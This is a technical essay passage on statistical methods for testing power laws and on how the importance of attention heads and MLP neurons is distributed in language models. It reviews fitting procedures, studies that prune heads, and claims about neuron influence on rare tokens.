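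Hippeläinen's $p$ for these distributions is a fraction of the range of values, whereas most people understand the 80/20 rule as describing the share of the total held by the top scorers. In his sample of 1,000, 79 percent of the observations fall in the lowest 21 percent of the range from smallest to largest. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the top 32 percent of an exponential distribution hold 68 percent of the total, regardless of sample size. An 80/20 split of the total therefore counts against an exponential, but it doesn't rule out the lognormal or the two-level shape.

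### Fitting and testing

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out the procedure that most researchers now follow. It starts with the cut-off, because few real quantities follow a power law all the way down. For each candidate $x_{\min}$, one discards the scores below it, fits a power law to the rest, and finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data, $S(x)$, and that of the fitted power law, $F(x)$:

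$$D = \max_{x \ge x_{\min}} |S(x) - F(x)|$$

The best cut-off has the smallest gap. A cut-off that is too low includes scores that don't follow the power law, and one that is too high leaves so few scores that chance widens the gap.

The fit itself uses maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent under which the observed scores would have been most probable. For a power law the answer is a short formula. If $n$ now counts only the scores above the cut-off, and $m$ is the average of $\ln(x_i/x_{\min})$ over those scores, then

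$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\hat\alpha - 1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose 20 heads lie above the cut-off and $m$ is 0.8. The estimate is then 2.25, with a standard error of 0.28. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.8, so we can't tell from these data even whether the mean is finite. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula treats the cut-off as known and the scores as independent, which they aren't when heads back each other up.

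The formula returns an exponent for any data, so the plausibility of the power law must be checked separately. Clauset and colleagues generate artificial datasets, about 2,500 for a result accurate to two decimal places. They draw values above the cut-off from the fitted power law and resample values below it from the real scores. They then put each artificial dataset through the whole fitting procedure and measure its gap $D$. The $p$-value is the fraction of artificial datasets with a larger gap than the real data. They reject the power law if this fraction is 0.1 or less.

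A high $p$-value here doesn't confirm the power law. It may only mean that the sample is small, or that several distributions fit equally well. So the procedure ends with a likelihood ratio, which compares the power law with a rival fitted to the same tail:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ln p_{\text{power}}(x_i) - \ln p_{\text{rival}}(x_i)\big]$$

A positive $\mathcal{R}$ favors the power law and a negative one favors the rival. Since chance alone can make $\mathcal{R}$ positive or negative, a method developed by the economist Quang Vuong estimates how much it would fluctuate if the two distributions fitted equally well. If $\mathcal{R}$ is within that range, the data don't favor either distribution. The main rival is the exponential when testing for a heavy tail, and usually the lognormal when testing for a power law.

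Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets for which others had proposed power laws. Seventeen passed the plausibility check. Only one, word frequencies in *Moby-Dick*, was a convincing power law, meaning that the power law fitted well and no alternative seemed reasonable. City populations passed easily ($p = 0.76$), and the exponential fitted them much worse. But the lognormal fitted them almost exactly as well as the power law, even with 580 cities above the cut-off. The lognormal could be ruled out for only one dataset, the sizes of web downloads, and the power law failed the plausibility check there too.

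### The straight line on a rank plot

Researchers often just draw a rank plot, fit a straight line by least squares and report $r^2$, the fraction of the variance that the line explains. A power law produces a straight line on logarithmic axes, but many other distributions produce a nearly straight one over the range that a small sample covers. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 points each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, all above the same minimum, and all three looked roughly straight.

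The same thing happens with heads. If we fit a line to the 20 largest exponential scores from the table on a rank plot, $r^2$ is 0.99. The slope would imply a power law with an $\alpha$ of about 3.9, although the scores don't follow one. The fit is good partly because sorted scores can only go down, so any reasonably smooth decline will lie close to some line. A low $r^2$ would be informative, but Clauset and colleagues note that it is rare whatever the true distribution.

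The logarithmic axis also gives the top-ranked heads much of the plot's width. In a plot of 144 heads, ranks 1 to 10 take up 46 percent of it.

The slope of the line estimates the exponent less reliably than the likelihood formula does, and its stated error can be far too small. Newman generated a million numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line fitted to their histogram on logarithmic axes gave 2.26 ± 0.02, while the likelihood formula gave 2.500 ± 0.002. Rank plots do better than histograms. In a similar test by Clauset and colleagues with 10,000 continuous values, the line on the rank plot gave 2.487, but the standard error from the regression was 0.0003, about a fortieth of the actual error. The standard error is too small because ordinary regression treats neighboring points on a rank plot as independent, when they share nearly all the same data.

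Where a deviation from a power law appears depends on the kind of plot. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) shows city sizes in Brazil, where the small cities depart from a power law. This departure appears at the right-hand end of the rank plot but at the left-hand end of the frequency distribution, so a reader who checks only the largest values may miss it.

The Hill estimator is a common alternative to fitting a line. It averages the logarithms of the $k$ largest scores relative to the next one down:

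$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{x_i}{x_{k+1}}$$

This estimates $\kappa$ directly, and $1 + 1/\hat\kappa$ equals the maximum likelihood estimate of $\alpha$ with the cut-off at $x_{k+1}$. Researchers usually draw a Hill plot, which shows how the estimate changes with $k$, and choose a stretch where it stays level. Clauset and colleagues call this choice subjective.

The estimator assumes a power law, so it can't show that there is one. For the exponential scores in the table, it gives an $\alpha$ of about 3.7 from the top 20 heads and 4.3 from the top ten. A true power law would give roughly the same $\alpha$ for both, so the difference is in principle a sign that the scores don't follow one. But the standard errors are about 0.6 and 1.1, so the difference can't be distinguished from chance.

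### Too few scores, or too many

In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the plausibility check could not reject a power law with 100 or fewer data points when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution. They suggest at least 50 scores above the cut-off for a reliable exponent, and they needed about 1,000 to locate the cut-off in a deliberately difficult case. Perhaps a few dozen of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would be in the tail. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024, so nearly all of them would have to follow the power law to provide 1,000 scores above the cut-off.

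A dataset may be large enough to distinguish a power law from an exponential but too small to distinguish it from a lognormal. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) studied the sizes of revisions that people make while writing essays. Across 1,598 revisions, the power law fit clearly better than the exponential, by 0.19 units of log-likelihood per revision. Its advantage over the lognormal was only 0.0003, with an interval from −0.0006 to 0.0011, which includes zero. From such evidence, a researcher could fairly claim a heavy tail but not a power law.

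The likelihood ratio may favor another distribution even when a small sample passes the plausibility check for a power law. In *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026), the shortest period had too little data for the plausibility check to reject the power law, but the likelihood ratio still strongly favored the lognormal. The comparison is therefore worth making even after a power law passes the check.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because the tests can then detect small departures from any simple formula. This will matter more for neurons, which number in the thousands per layer, than for heads. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) examined the amounts held in unspent Bitcoin outputs. A lognormal and a power law with an exponential cut-off both fitted better than a pure power law, but both failed the plausibility check. The gaps between these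 two formulas and the data were 7 to 20 times as large as those typical of artificial data. A likelihood ratio can therefore identify the better of two candidates even when both are wrong.

### Noise and the choice of cut-off

Noise can make a true power law look like another distribution. Every measured score includes some noise, and the smallest scores are mostly noise. In the earlier example of heads with no real effect, averaging absolute changes gave each head a score of about 0.08. If the true scores fell as $r^{-1}$ from a top score of 1, only the first twelve heads would have true scores above 0.08, and the rank plot would flatten after that. If the researcher averages signed changes instead, about half of the useless heads get negative scores, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, and the remaining small scores drop steeply.

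A researcher can avoid this problem by setting the cut-off above the noise, which can be estimated from the repeated ablations described earlier. A cut-off that is too high is safer than one that is too low. When Clauset and colleagues varied the cut-off on artificial data, the error in the estimated exponent grew quickly as the cut-off fell below its true value, but only slowly as it rose above it. However, a higher cut-off leaves even fewer heads for the fit.

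The cut-off can also affect whether one distribution clearly fits better than another. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) fitted distributions to the distances that each of 200 people traveled. With a cut-off of 0.25 km, the lognormal fit better for 72 percent of them. With a cut-off of 1 km, this fell to 30.5 percent, and nearly half of the cases became inconclusive. The median exponent rose from 1.44 to 1.83 over the same range. The lognormal still led at every cut-off, but reporting only one would have misrepresented how secure the result was. A fit for heads or neurons at a single cut-off needs the same caution.

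### Pooling layers

The title of the mobility paper refers to a further problem: a power law in pooled data may come from mixing groups that don't follow one. In a neural network the groups could be layers. Suppose that the scores within each layer follow an exponential distribution, but their typical size differs from layer to layer. Write $\lambda$ for one divided by a layer's mean score. If $\lambda$ varies across layers according to a gamma distribution, a common bell-like shape for positive quantities, with shape $k$ and scale $\theta$, then the pooled survival function is

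$$P(X \ge x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda x}\, g(\lambda)\, d\lambda = (1 + \theta x)^{-k}$$

where $g$ is the gamma density. For large $x$ this is a power law with $\alpha = k + 1$, although no single layer has a heavy tail. With only twelve layers the match is approximate, and far enough out the pooled tail becomes exponential again. But 144 scores would rarely reach that far.

A heavy tail in scores pooled across layers can come from differences between the layers. One way to check is to divide every score by the median score in its layer before pooling. If the tail disappears, those differences produced it. Fitting each layer separately is a more direct check, but it is practical only for neurons, since a layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and just twelve attention heads.

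A heavy tail produced by pooling heads from different layers is still a fact about the model, and someone choosing which heads to prune across all layers can use it. But the explanation would be whatever makes some layers matter more than others, since no small group of heads dominates its own layer.

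## How unevenly is importance spread over attention heads?

Most of the evidence about attention heads comes from pruning experiments, in which researchers delete heads and measure how much performance falls. These experiments consistently show that a model can lose many heads with little effect on a given task. They provide much less evidence about how much more important the top heads are than the rest, which is where a power law would be visible.

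### From translation models to OPT-66B

Two papers from 2019 started this line of work. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues pruned heads using learned, partly random gates and concluded that specialized heads contribute most and the others can be removed. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig scored each head's importance to choose which ones to remove. Both groups found that models performed only slightly worse after losing heads, as Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*.

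Later papers adopted the score from Michel and colleagues. If $A_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on input $x$, the score is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| A_h(x)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}(x)}{\partial A_h(x)} \right|$$

This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement, except that the score ignores the direction of the change, so a head that hurts the prediction scores as high as one that helps it by the same amount.

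Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, 2023) applied this score to OPT-66B, an open language model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads (64 layers of 72). They studied in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without further training. They tested the model on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt. For each task, they ranked the heads by score, set the outputs of the lowest tenth to zero, tested the model again, and repeated this with the next tenth. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70 percent of the heads were removed.

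They also pruned heads using a single ranking for all tasks, and pruned whole MLP blocks the same way. The table shows average accuracy in percent with five examples in the prompt.

| Share removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 59 | 59 | 58 | 59 | 58 | 58 | 57 | 53 |
| MLP blocks | 59 | 60 | 56 | 48 | 42 | 38 | – | – |

With the common ranking, the loss is two points at 60 percent and six at 70 percent, so the flat part ends at roughly 70 percent. A six-point loss is also larger than it looks, because several of the tasks offer only two answers and guessing alone would keep the average far above zero.

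Removing MLP blocks lowers accuracy much sooner than removing attention heads. A block has about as many parameters as 144 heads, but the difference remains when the number of parameters removed is equal. Removing either 60 percent of the heads or 30 percent of the blocks deletes about 13 billion parameters, but accuracy falls by two points when heads are removed and eleven when blocks are.

Blocks also vary a good deal in importance. In GPT-2 small, the first block mattered most for name completion. In OPT-66B, with at most one example in the prompt, removing any one of the first 30 blocks left accuracy on most tasks the same or higher. On two tasks, however, removing certain individual blocks changed accuracy by up to 20 points, sometimes raising it.

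In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched the heads and blocks of LLaMA-13B together for the ten components that jointly best controlled its answers to small sums such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". The ten were 8 of the 1,600 heads and 2 of the 40 blocks, so a block was ten times as likely as a head to be selected. In LLaMA-7B, a search for 15 components selected 14 of the 1,024 heads and 1 of the 32 blocks, so a block was only about 2.3 times as likely to be selected.

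The important heads in OPT-66B were partly the same from task to task. Bansal and colleagues found that head rankings were positively correlated between every pair of tasks, although less strongly for a long reading-comprehension task. They also looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Only a small set of heads did both steps well, and that set overlapped to varying degrees with the heads that mattered for the tasks. This fits the earlier conclusion about specialized heads, but the overlap was far from complete, so other kinds of head matter too.

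### Heads that write almost nothing

A head can be dispensable because its output is close to zero. The output is a weighted average of value vectors, one for each token that the head can attend to. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, a pattern called an attention sink, and that token's value vector is often very short. Such a head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A head that spreads its attention over several tokens with short value vectors also adds almost nothing, even though its attention pattern looks normal.

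Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore measured six properties of each head:

| Property | Inactive if |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High |
| Entropy of the attention weights (how widely the head spreads its attention) | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Short |
| Average length of all value vectors | Short |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Short |
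| Average length of the head's output | Short |

They used each property's raw value and that value divided by its average over the heads in the same layer, which gives twelve scores. They tested the scores on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. While a model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they set to zero the output of every head whose score passed a threshold. They then loosened the threshold to remove more heads, up to 30 percent of them.

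On average, a model could lose 12.2 percent of its heads and stay within 1 percent of its original accuracy. The share ranged from 5.8 percent in one Qwen2.5 model to 20.6 percent in one OLMo-2 model. Only 4.6 percent of heads could be identified as removable by their attention to the first token, the usual sign of a "dormant" head in earlier work. The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output vector relative to its layer, which performed best for eight of the 14 models.

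The procedure chose heads separately for each input, so the 12 percent is not a fixed group of useless heads. A head that was inactive on one question could be active on the next, and deleting it permanently might do harm. The average also uses the best of eleven scores for each model, judged on the same exam, so it would be lower with one score fixed in advance.

The 12 percent here is compatible with the 60 or 70 percent in OPT-66B. Bansal and colleagues ranked heads by their estimated effect on the tasks, whereas here a head with a large output counts as active even if that output is irrelevant to the question. The models and the tolerated loss of accuracy also differ.

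In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, marking 15 percent of the heads as inactive on MMLU required an output-length threshold of 0.46 of the layer average. If output lengths followed an exponential distribution, the lowest 15 percent would lie below 0.16 of the average, so the heads are more alike at the low end than an exponential would make them. But a threshold this near the bottom of the distribution can't distinguish a lognormal from a power law, because both can reproduce it. The lognormal would need a standard deviation of 0.59 in the logarithm, and its top tenth of heads would hold 24 percent of the total output length. The power law would need an $\alpha$ of 2.7, and its top tenth would hold 38 percent.

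The distribution of scores also does not determine how many heads can be removed from a model. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples or preferences) hardly changed the score distributions in any of the model families. After fine-tuning, however, the share of removable heads rose from 8.3 percent to between 19 and 21 percent in OLMo-2-7B and fell from 17.1 to 11.0 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

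### Differences between layers

In OPT-66B, the important heads are mainly in the middle layers. Bouchaffra found a similar pattern in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 704 heads in 22 layers. The heads' approximate Shapley values on 500 school mathematics problems were highest in layers 8 to 16, while the early and late layers had many low-scoring heads. These values are based on attention patterns rather than the loss, so they are weak evidence that the middle layers matter most to TinyLlama's answers.

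A pruning test on GPT-2 gives the score some support. Bouchaffra measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which was 28.4 in the intact model. Removing the lowest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of heads raised it to 30.1, 31.6 and 33.4, while removing a random 20 percent raised it to about 38. When less than about 12 percent of heads were removed, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less than removal by score.

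Unlike the curve for OPT-66B, this one has no flat part. The models, tasks and measures all differ. Perplexity responds to any change in the probability of the right token, whereas accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable. The leading answer can therefore lose much of its margin without affecting accuracy, so accuracy curves tend to look flatter than perplexity curves.

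Scores also differ in scale between layers, which makes it harder to fit a distribution to the pooled scores. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that in Llama-3.2-3B, a head's value vector of length 1.0 could be the largest in the first layer or the smallest in the last. Dividing each score by its layer's average before pooling makes the scores comparable but reorders the heads considerably.

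Important heads don't always cluster by layer. JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, trained a transformer with 48 heads on each of 40 tables of data and found important heads scattered over all six layers. They scored heads as Michel and colleagues did and compared several orders of removal at four depths of pruning, which gave 160 cases. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first worked best in 116 cases. Random removal worked best in 29, perhaps because many of the heads in those cases were nearly interchangeable.

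### Helpful, harmful and irrelevant heads

Nam and colleagues use learned gates to sort heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant ones. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) has since applied this division to overconfident errors. The table gives the share of heads in each group for three kinds of task in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The last column shows how many heads were facilitating in all ten repetitions of the fit, as a range over four models.

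| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating in all ten fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Commonsense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% |

For syntax and commonsense questions, about a quarter of the heads are enough in any one fit, which is close to the 30 percent that remained in OPT-66B. Mathematics needs about half. Solutions in the mathematics data take many steps, so more heads contribute and fewer can be replaced by other heads. Across all tasks, 84 percent of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit, so most "irrelevant" heads are irrelevant only while certain other heads are present.

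A head's importance can also depend on whether the prompt states a task with an instruction or with examples. Nam and colleagues fitted gates that closed some heads to disable learning from examples while preserving the ability to follow a written instruction, or the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, and tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. The gates that disabled instruction following cut accuracy from 98 percent to zero when the prompt gave an instruction, but only to 92 percent when it gave examples. The gates meant to disable learning from examples were less selective, and also lowered accuracy with an instruction to 21 percent.

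These gates can't provide evidence for or against a power law, because no gate can exceed 1. If one facilitating head contributes a hundred times as much as another, both may still have a gate of 1. The distribution of gate values shows how many heads a task needs, but not how much their contributions differ.

### Half up, half down

Yan and colleagues measured effects with no such ceiling. They gave models sentences such as "The technician told the customer that she", and compared the probabilities of a continuation that fits a gender stereotype and one that goes against it. They then replaced the attention weights of selected heads with the weights from the same sentence with "he", and recorded the relative change in the ratio of the two probabilities. The table shows the best single head and the best larger sets found by a greedy search, which adds one head at a time. The WinoGender dataset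 contains 44 sentences, and WinoBias contains 160.

| Model and dataset | Best single head | Best 10% of heads | Best 40% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WinoGender | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| GPT-2 small, WinoBias | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.120 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 0.189 | 0.208 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoBias | 0.377 | 0.391 | 0.420 |

On WinoBias, one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has 88 percent of the effect of the best 57 heads, but on WinoGender the best single head has only 38 percent. This is strong concentration for one narrow output, and it varies greatly between two datasets meant to measure the same thing. The shape of the tail can't be inferred from these figures, because the effects of the heads below the top one could follow a power law or a lognormal, or all be equal.

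The effects of individual heads are also not additive. In Llama-3.2-1B, Yan and colleagues ranked heads by their individual effects on WinoGender. Replacing the top 10 percent together gave a score of 0.450, and extending the set to the top 40 percent lowered the score to 0.366. Choosing the heads jointly gave 2.449 for a set of the same size.

Yan and colleagues report that in every model they examined, about half of the heads pushed the metric up and about half pushed it down. They state this "half-half" rule in one sentence, without counts for each model or a statistical test, and their evidence for heads comes mainly from measurements of gender bias. Noise would also produce an even split if most heads had no real effect on the metric, so the rule doesn't establish that half of the heads counteract the other half. By comparison, Nam and colleagues found that at most 1.3 percent of heads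 interfered in all ten fits.

If the split is real, however, it matters a great deal for rankings by absolute size. Suppose that 144 heads have additive effects of 1, -1/2, 1/3, -1/4 and so on. The top head then accounts for 18 percent of the absolute total, 32 percent of the positive total and 145 percent of the net total. Replacing the top ten heads by absolute size would change the metric by 0.65, less than replacing the top head alone, because five of the ten have negative effects. Replacing the ten strongest positive heads would change it by 2.1.

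A ranking by absolute size also combines helpful and harmful heads, whose tails may have different shapes. If only the helpful heads follow a power law, for example, the combined ranking could hide this. Fitting the two groups separately avoids the problem, but in GPT-2 small it leaves about 72 heads in each group, before the researcher discards those below the cut-off.

### Why a flat pruning curve is not a power law

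None of these studies bases its conclusions on a power law fitted to head scores and tested against a lognormal or an exponential. They use the scores to rank heads, map them by layer or set thresholds. The pruning curve comes closest to showing the whole distribution, and a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall may look like evidence of a power law.

If the effects of heads are additive, removing the lowest-scoring heads reduces performance by exactly the share of importance that those heads hold. The table gives this share for the four distributions of 144 heads from the previous section.

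| Shape of the scores | Lowest 50% removed | Lowest 70% removed | Lowest 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $r^{-1}$ | 12% | 22% | 41% |
| Power law, $r^{-0.5}$ | 31% | 48% | 73% |
| Exponential | 16% | 34% | 68% |
| Two levels | 6% | 8% | 10% |

The two-level distribution, which has no tail, gives the flattest curve. The flatter power law loses importance faster than the exponential at every point in the table. So a pruning curve that stays level until 70 percent of the heads are removed fits two groups of heads, a large dispensable one and a smaller important one, at least as well as it fits a power law.

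The flat first 70 percent of a pruning curve is also weak evidence about the tail of the distribution, because it comes from removing the lowest-scoring heads, most of which would fall below the cut-off of a power-law fit. Differences among the strongest heads affect only the last part of the curve, where so little of the model still works that a head's effect may be very different from its effect in the intact model.

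In practice, the effects of removing individual heads don't add up, which can flatten the curve further. Other components can compensate for the first heads removed (self-repair), and accuracy can stay the same while the model's margin for the correct answer shrinks. A model whose heads all mattered equally could still have a flat curve if it had several copies of everything it needed, because performance would fall only when the last copies were removed.

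The published curves and gate values suggest that, for a single task, a model depends on only a minority of its heads, usually between a quarter and a half. They don't show how importance is distributed within that minority. OPT-66B has enough heads to study this, since even the top 30 percent would provide about 1,380 scores. But the scores would have to keep their signs, and any fitted distribution would have to account for differences between layers.

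## Does the importance of neurons follow a power law?

One layer of GPT-2 small has far more neurons than the whole model has attention heads, so it provides far more scores for testing a power law. Liu, Wang and Li (2025) made the most direct claim that neuron importance follows one in *Emergent Specialization*, a study of how language models predict rare tokens. They ranked neurons in the last MLP layer by influence and reported that influence follows a power law over part of the ranking, with a few neurons at the top having more influence than the power law predicts.

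They used GPT-2 models and Pythia, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. For each neuron in the last MLP layer, they replaced the activation with its mean over 25,088 tokens of web text and averaged the absolute change in the loss on rare tokens.

Only the final layer normalization and the unembedding come after this layer, so no later head or neuron can compensate for the missing one. Using a single layer also avoids the false power law that can appear when neurons from different layers are pooled. However, the result covers only neurons that act directly on the logits, and the importance of neurons in earlier layers may follow a different distribution.

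The scores formed three groups on a rank plot. The table gives the size of each group in Pythia-410M. The middle group's percentage is misprinted, but subtracting the other two from 100 gives 10.9 percent.

| Group | Share of neurons | Position on the rank plot |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 1.7% | Above the line that fits the middle group |
| Power law | 10.9% | Roughly on a straight line |
| Rapid decay | 87.4% | Increasingly far below the line |

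The name "plateau" is misleading, because the neurons in this group don't have equal scores. Liu and colleagues extended the middle line to the top ranks and measured how far the actual scores lay above it:

$$\delta(r) = \ln \Delta_r - (\beta - \kappa \ln r)$$

Here $\Delta_r$ is the score at rank $r$, and $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are the height and slope of the line. In the plateau, $\delta$ stays above some positive value. If the scores themselves were level, the top neurons would fall below the extended line.

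*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) found the same three groups in six models, three from each family, with about 1 percent of neurons in the plateau. For common tokens, it found a smooth power law and no plateau. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) made the same comparison in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models and reported the only fitted exponent.

### How straight is the straight stretch?

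The power-law group runs from the top 1.7 percent of neurons to the top 12.6 percent, a 7.4-fold range in rank, which is less than one power of ten. The text of the first paper implies the same range if its logarithms are natural, since the plateau ends at a log rank of about 3 (rank 20) and the straight stretch ends at about 5 (rank 148).

If rank 20 is 1.7 percent of the neurons and rank 148 is 12.6 percent, there are about 1,180 neurons in total. That seems too few for a layer of Pythia-410M, since GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer and less than a third as many parameters. The plot may show only part of the layer, or the ranks and percentages may come from different plots. The straight stretch could therefore contain about 130 neurons or well over 300.

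To estimate the slope at rank $r$, Liu and colleagues compared the score there with the score at rank $2.718r$. Only two such comparisons fit in the straight stretch without overlapping. They then used an algorithm to divide the ranking where the slope changed sharply, and checked the boundaries by hand. This procedure can find a middle section with a fairly steady slope even in scores that don't follow a power law.

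The table shows how the slope of the rank plot would change under three distributions, relative to its value at the top 1.7 percent.

| Distribution | Top 1.7% | Top 12.6% | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lognormal | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 13 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 39 |

A lognormal becomes only 1.5 times as steep across the straight stretch, between 1.7 and 12.6 percent of neurons, and then much steeper over the remaining 87.4 percent. It would therefore produce both a nearly straight section and a rapid decay. A line fitted to the straight stretch would have an $r^2$ of about 0.99 or higher if the distribution were lognormal or exponential.

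The size of the slope is more informative than its steadiness. Under an exponential, scores would fall by about half across the stretch, whereas with Liu's exponent they would fall by a factor of 40. That exponent comes from common tokens, but Liu describes the middle of the ranking for rare tokens as similar. If they are similar, the scores spread out far more than an exponential allows. A lognormal could still produce a fall of that size if the logarithm of the score had a standard deviation of about 3.8.

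None of the three papers compares the power law with a lognormal or an exponential, or runs the plausibility check that Clauset and colleagues recommend. Even a proper comparison might be inconclusive, because the straight stretch probably contains fewer than 580 neurons, and 580 cities were too few to distinguish a lognormal from a power law.

The lognormal is a serious candidate because a neuron's score is roughly a product when ablation changes the loss only slightly. The factors are how much the neuron's activation varies, how long its output vector is, and how closely that vector lines up with the direction that changes the loss. A product of several quantities that vary independently tends toward a lognormal distribution.

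### Are the top neurons a separate group?

A single lognormal can't explain the plateau, because the top of its rank plot bends below the extended line. The plateau must therefore come from a separate group of neurons, some other distribution, or chance.

Chance can produce surprisingly large deviations at the top of a ranking. If $n$ scores come independently from a pure power law, the logarithm of the score at rank $r$ varies between samples with a standard deviation of

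$$\kappa\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=r}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}}$$

With Liu's $\kappa$ of 1.84, this is 2.4 at rank 1 and 0.48 at rank 15. Liu reports that the top 15 to 20 neurons lie more than 0.5 above the line, so their scores are at least 1.6 times the predicted ones. Neighboring points are not independent, so chance can easily raise the whole group together. A deviation of 0.5 in one model is therefore weak evidence that these neurons form a separate group.

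The same upward deviation in six models is harder to attribute to chance. If luck were the only cause, the top neurons would lie below the line about as often as above it, and all six models would show a rise only about one time in 64. That figure assumes the models are independent, but models in the same family learn from largely the same text. So a small group of neurons probably has extra influence on rare tokens, but its size is uncertain. Estimates range from 15 or 20 neurons, less than 0.7 percent of the layer, to 1.7 percent.

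These neurons might resemble ones that Stolfo and colleagues had found earlier, which adjust logits in proportion to token frequency. Liu and colleagues took their ablation method from that work. Such a neuron would change the loss on many rare tokens at once, so it would rank much higher in an average over all of them than a neuron that mattered only for one rare word.

### The power law for common tokens

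For common tokens, Liu reports a $\kappa$ of 1.84 ± 0.12 and an $r^2$ of 0.94. This corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 1.54, low enough for the mean to be infinite. If this power law held for every neuron in the layer, the top neuron would have 55 percent of the total score and the top ten would have 91 percent.

An $r^2$ of 0.94 would be meaningful if the fit covered every neuron and weighted them equally. A straight line fitted to a whole layer of lognormal scores would have an $r^2$ of only about 0.82, and one fitted to exponential scores about 0.61. The 0.94 may be the best evidence for a power law in the three papers, but it would mean little if the fit covered only the upper part of the ranking.

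But Liu also reports that 95 percent of neurons lie within 0.1 of the line on the logarithmic scale. Under the same assumptions, both figures can be right only if the other 5 percent, more than 150 neurons in a layer of at least 3,072, typically miss the line by a factor of six or more. The power law may still describe the important neurons well if these outliers are at the bottom of the ranking, but if they are at the top, it fails in the tail, the part of the distribution that the claim is about.

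The 95 percent figure also doesn't rule out a plateau for common tokens, since a plateau of 15 to 20 neurons would fit easily within the remaining 5 percent. The evidence that rare and common tokens differ in this way therefore has to come from the plots.

### What counts as rare, and as influential

The papers define rare tokens differently. The first defines them as correctly spelled English words in the lower half of the frequency ranking. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu and colleagues used tokens below the 15th percentile, excluding the very rarest because these behaved inconsistently. They report that the pattern held at other thresholds, but the result doesn't extend to the excluded tokens. The main text of Liu's paper divides tokens at the 50th percentile, but its appendix defines rare tokens as those appearing fewer than 100 times in a large corpus and common ones as those appearing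 more than 10,000 times.

The score also counts help and harm alike, because it averages absolute changes. Liu and colleagues separate neurons that boost rare tokens from those that suppress them, but the main ranking includes both. A ranking by average signed change could have a different shape.

The scores are not fully independent either, because plateau neurons tend to activate together. In Pythia-2.8B, capturing 95 percent of the variance in their activations took 72 percent as many dimensions as neurons, compared with 89 percent for random neurons. The usual standard errors are therefore probably too small.

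Liu and colleagues connect the power law to heavy tails in the model's weights. They computed the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix for the weights of each group of neurons and used the Hill estimator on the largest ones to estimate the tail exponent. The exponents were 1.6 to 4.3 for groups that boost or suppress rare tokens, and 6.4 to 9.3 for random groups. They write that values below 2 typically indicate a heavy tail, but only three of the ten rare-token groups fall below 2. More importantly, these eigenvalues describe how the weights of a group are correlated, so a heavy tail in them doesn't imply a heavy tail in the influence of individual neurons.

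Concentration in the last MLP layer also doesn't mean that a few attention heads control it. In GPT-2 XL, removing the head with the largest effect reduced the activation of the plateau neurons by 8.2 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for a random head and 45 percent for all heads in a layer.

Together, the three papers make a good case that influence on rare tokens is very uneven across neurons in the last MLP layer. They also suggest that the distribution has a heavy tail, but they support a power law over a limited range at best.

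### Do different tasks share their important neurons?

Liu and colleagues averaged over many tokens, so their ranking can't show whether the top neurons matter for other kinds of prediction. Earlier researchers disagreed about how much single neurons matter. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that networks that generalize well rely less on single units or single combinations of units. They also found that a unit's preference for one class is a poor guide to its importance for the task. A neuron that is easy to interpret may therefore be unimportant to the network's performance.

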